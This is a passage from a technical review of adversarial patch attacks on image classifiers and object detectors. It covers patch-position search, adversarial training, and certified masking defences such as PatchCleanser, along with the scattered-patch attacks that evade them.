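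These rates cover only the images that each model classifies correctly without a patch, so the two columns describe different sets of images. Training against faint perturbations often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as Rao and colleagues point out, so an adversarially trained model can have a lower attack success rate than a standard model and still make more mistakes overall. Suppose the standard model classifies 76% of clean images correctly and the adversarially trained model 60% (both figures are invented). With the 50-pixel plate patch at a random position, the robust test error would be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.39 = 54% for the standard model and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.36 = 62% for the adversarially trained one.

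Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches on three standard networks, so some of the adversarially trained model's resistance may just be poor transfer from those networks. The success rate at the best patch position on the adversarially trained model is unknown because the PatchMap sweep covers only the standard ResNet-50.

### Patches made for the trained model

Wu and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by using white-box access to optimise the patch content on the trained model. Their first attacks used fixed positions, with adversarial eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of a face photograph and stickers at set places on a stop sign.

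Training against faint perturbations gave limited protection. The most resistant face model was less than 40% accurate under strong eyeglass attacks. Without any attack, its accuracy was below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the standard model. Under the strongest sticker attack, the number of correctly classified stop signs rose from 10 of 40 (25%) to 17 (42.5%).

Adversarial training did work against the faint perturbations it was designed for. One face model, trained on perturbations that grew in stages up to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, classified 73.6% of photographs correctly under a faint attack that fooled the standard model every time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem is a mismatch between the faint perturbations used in training and physical attacks.

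They therefore trained models on images with rectangles covering about 10% of the area. They positioned each rectangle with the grey-rectangle scan and then optimised its content. The table gives percentage accuracy on faces with a universal patch at a random position.

| Training | 5% of the image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faint perturbations | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
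| Rectangles, 100 × 50 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Rectangles, 70 × 70 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

Wu and colleagues tried eight versions of training on faint perturbations on faces. Against the smallest patch, all eight did worse than no defence. But on traffic signs, the best version helped at every patch size, raising accuracy from 33% to 51% when the patch covered 20% of the image.

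Training on rectangles kept accuracy above 96% for patches covering up to 15% of the image, but most of this protection was gone at 25%. On stop signs, it raised accuracy under the strongest sticker attack to 90.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the full set of traffic signs without an attack from 98.7% to 92.5%.

None of these tests included a search for the patch's position, so they don't show whether an attacker could find places where the trained models still fail.

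### Position search against patch-trained models

Rao and colleagues ran that test on 32 × 32 pixel images from CIFAR-10 and the German traffic-sign set. They trained one ResNet-20 for each placement rule, using equal numbers of clean images and images with an 8 × 8 patch outside the centre. They optimised each training patch for 25 gradient steps, and they also trained a separate model on patches of random pixels.

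The table gives the robust test error in per cent, first for patches at random positions and then for patches that the attack also tried moving four times per round. The lighter attack uses 50 rounds and 3 restarts. The stronger one uses 33 restarts of 100 or 1,000 rounds each.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, lighter attack | CIFAR-10, stronger attack | Traffic signs, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
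| None | 99.7 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.4 / 98.8 |
| Random pixels, random position | 86.6 / 88.9 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 69.2 / 79.9 |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 35.3 / 48.4 | 82.1 / 85.1 | 85.6 / 93.9 |
| Adversarial, random position | 16.8 / 25.7 | 60.9 / 63.3 | 11.3 / 16.4 |
| Adversarial, one trial move per round | 18.4 / 26.0 | 54.2 / 62.8 | 7.6 / 10.4 |
| Adversarial, four trial moves per round | 14.2 / 24.4 | 39.6 / 45.1 | 7.4 / 10.6 |

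On CIFAR-10, the lighter attack at random positions already makes the standard model fail on 99.7% of images. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so a position search could add at most three errors, however good its positions were. This is a ceiling effect. (The drop to 99.6% is a single image, which the attacks' random starting points could easily explain.)

Patch training moves the model away from this ceiling, so the effect of position becomes visible. Searching for a position raises the error by 13.1 points on the model trained with fixed patches and by 8.9 points on the one trained with random positions. The second model gets about 9.1% of images wrong without a patch. The patch adds about 7.7 points to that at random positions and 16.6 points, more than twice as much, after a search.

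Position also made a large difference for PatchMap's patches on a standard ResNet-50, which was not adversarially trained. Position can matter whenever the attack would otherwise fail often, because the patch is weak or the model is resistant.

### Stronger attacks

Under the stronger attack, searching adds only 2.4 points on the CIFAR-10 model trained with random positions, probably because the 33 restarts already try many positions. The patch content also improves with more gradient steps. At random positions, going from 100 to 1,000 steps raises this model's error from 18.1% to 57.2%, while going from 3 to 30 restarts with 100 steps raises it to 33.0%. But on the model trained with one trial move per round, the benefit of searching grows slightly under the stronger attack, from 7.6 to 8.6 points.

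A model trained with the patch at one fixed position may be protected only there. On traffic signs, such a model has an error of 3.0% when the attacker uses the same position and 85.6% when the attacker uses random ones, which is worse than the 69.2% error of the model trained on random pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore suggest that position may matter more than content in training. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, with errors of 82.1% for the fixed position and 99.7% for random pixels, so which matters more probably depends on the dataset.

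Training with four trial moves gives the lowest error on CIFAR-10, 45.1% under the strongest attack compared with 63.3% for training with patches at random positions. It doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images for either dataset.

Adversarial training also nearly eliminates the effect of universal patches, the kind that an attacker would place with a mask or a saliency map. A universal patch made for one CIFAR-10 class caused a robust test error of 74.8% on the standard model and 9.1% on the adversarially trained one, which gets 8.8% wrong with no patch. A better position might still make such a patch more effective, but Rao and colleagues used one position for all images and didn't test this.

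### The cost of searching during training

Each trial move takes an extra forward pass, which slows training. Rao and colleagues therefore repeated the training and gave every rule 50 forward passes per patch. This allows 50 gradient steps at a random position, 25 steps with one trial move each, or 10 steps with four trial moves each. The table gives the robust test error in per cent under the strong attack with four trial moves.

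| Placement in training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 steps | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| One trial move, 25 steps | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Four trial moves, 10 steps | 56.5 | 23.2 |

On CIFAR-10, random placement works best by a wide margin. Its 35.7% is also better than the 45.1% from the longer training with four trial moves, which used 125 forward passes per patch. For this dataset, the developer would have done better to use the extra computation on the patch's content. On traffic signs, one trial move works best.

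The comparison favours random placement because it counts only forward passes. Each gradient step also needs a backward pass, so the totals are 100 passes for random placement, 75 for one trial move and 60 for four. Rao and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Increasing the steps at random positions from 25 to 50 lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by 28 points but raised it on traffic signs by almost 4.

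### Fewer vulnerable positions

To see where the trained models were still vulnerable, Rao and colleagues restarted their attack 1,000 times with 10 rounds each and mapped where the patches ended up. The attack could succeed at nearly every allowed position on the standard model and the one trained on random pixels, but only in particular areas on the models trained with adversarial patches. In their example, none of the 1,000 restarts succeeded against the model trained with four trial moves.

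Many patches also stopped at positions where they caused no error, so the local search often gets stuck. However, an attack of ten rounds is weak. The same model fails on 45.1% of images under the stronger attack, so the maps make the model look safer than it is.

If training does leave fewer damaging positions, an attacker who searches by querying the model will need more queries to find one.

### Patch training for object detectors

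According to *IPG* (2025), robustness to patches is hard to maintain partly because patch placement varies. Maintaining it is harder for object detectors, which find and label every object in a scene, because an attacker can put a patch on each one. A position search during training would have to cover every object.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, use gradients to avoid this search:

1. Choose a random square inside the box around an object, usually near the middle.
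2. Divide it into 64 smaller squares and compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass.
3. Keep the half with the largest average gradients and put adversarial content only there.
4. Add a faint perturbation to the whole image.

They tested how well their trained detector found people, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms. Against adversarial patches, the standard detector scored 37.3, one trained only on faint perturbations scored 56.1, and theirs scored 77.6. Against clothing covered with an adversarial texture, the same three detectors scored 0.2, 30.5 and 60.2.

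When Li and colleagues picked half of the small squares at random instead of by gradient, the score fell to 59.0 against patches and 14.2 against the texture. This is good evidence that gradients can help choose where to put adversarial content during training. Li and colleagues didn't test a gradient-free scan, so the result doesn't show that gradients work better than one.

A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against patches, slightly below the standard detector. Training on faint perturbations therefore also helped against patches here, as it did on traffic signs in Wu and colleagues' tests, but not against small patches on faces.

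### Masks that cover every position

Patch training reduces the number of damaging positions but does not guarantee that none remain. Certified masking defences can give that guarantee for individual images if the patch is below a known size. The best-known is PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022).

PatchCleanser needs a set of masks such that any patch, wherever it is, fits completely inside at least one of them. A 32-pixel patch has 193 possible positions along each side of a 224-pixel image. A 64-pixel mask fully covers 33 of them, so six masks per side, or 36 in total, are enough. The defence then works like this:

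1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier gets right under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, some mask A hides the patch completely. With A applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier gets it right. If all the answers in step 1 agree, they must therefore be correct. A wrong minority answer can't pass step 2, because adding A brings back the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the image under A passes step 2, and if it is in the majority, step 3 returns it.

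Choosing the patch's position well gains an attacker nothing on a certified image. In tests by Lyu, Lin and colleagues (*CertMask*, 2026), PatchCleanser with a ResNet correctly classified 81.6% of clean ImageNet images and certified 53.0% against patches covering 2% of the image. Patches of that size can therefore fool it on at most 35% of the images it gets right, whatever their content or position. PatchMap's smaller 25-pixel patches, at their best positions, fool an undefended ResNet-50 on about 80% of the images it gets right.

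Lyu and colleagues propose a faster defence that uses a single round of masking, with at least six masks covering each possible patch position. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, the defence returns a class with exactly six votes, or the majority class if no class has exactly six. With a vision transformer and patches covering 2% of the image, they report 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

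The rule, as the article describes it, appears to have a gap. If six of 100 masks cover the patch and the patch works under the other 94, the correct class gets exactly six votes and wins. But if the patch fails under one of those 94, the correct class gets seven votes and loses to the majority. Lyu and colleagues put their proofs in an extended version of the article. Unless those proofs rely on a stricter rule, the comparison with PatchCleanser overstates what their defence guarantees.

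An image may already contain a patch when PatchCleanser receives it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that existing masking defences, including PatchCleanser, can't certify such an image if the patch changes the classifier's answer. Their defence, which uses up to four masks at once, returned the correct answer with a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the classifier. The extra masks make clean images harder to certify. For 32-pixel patches, it certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

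### Patches spread over the image

All of these guarantees assume that one mask can cover the whole patch. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) breaks this assumption by scattering the patch over the image in pieces of at least 7 × 7 pixels. It uses white-box access to choose their positions and content. The attack first gives each candidate piece a transparency value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values with gradient steps. It then keeps the pieces with the highest values, up to a fixed total area, and optimises their pixels. Throughout, it blanks out random parts of the image so that the remaining pieces work without the hidden ones.

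With patches covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph in total, this attack reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 4.4% without a defence and 10.2% with PatchCleanser. Two attacks with ordinary square patches did almost as well against the undefended model, but PatchCleanser restored accuracy to 89.1% for a square at a random position and 89.5% for one whose position Rao and colleagues' attack had optimised. Optimising the position of a single square gave no advantage against PatchCleanser, which is expected because its masks cover every position.

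PatchCleanser also certified the wrong answer on 49.8% of the images with scattered patches, because the classifier gave the same wrong answer under every pair of masks. The guarantee doesn't cover scattered patches, so this doesn't contradict it, but a user can't tell from the certificate whether the guarantee applies.

Scattering the pieces doesn't defeat PatchCleanser by itself. When He and colleagues left out the random blanking, PatchCleanser restored accuracy to at least 86.7%. The defender can respond by hiding two regions at once, but a full two-round check then takes about 198,000 classifier runs per image. Running only the first round takes less computation and raised accuracy from 10.2% to 16.3%.

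An attacker without the model's weights could choose the positions and content using a surrogate model, but would succeed less often. Scattered patches covering 6% of the image, made using a DenseNet-121, fooled a ResNet-50 on 45.3% of images.

He and colleagues also attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Patches covering 3% of the image reduced accuracy to 57.3% for a network trained on faint perturbations and 29.6% for one trained on Wu and colleagues' rectangles. Patches covering 12% reduced it to 13.0% and 0.9%, respectively. The two networks have different architectures, so the comparison is rough. But the attack also limits how much the pixels change, so its scattered pieces probably resemble a faint perturbation more than a solid rectangle.
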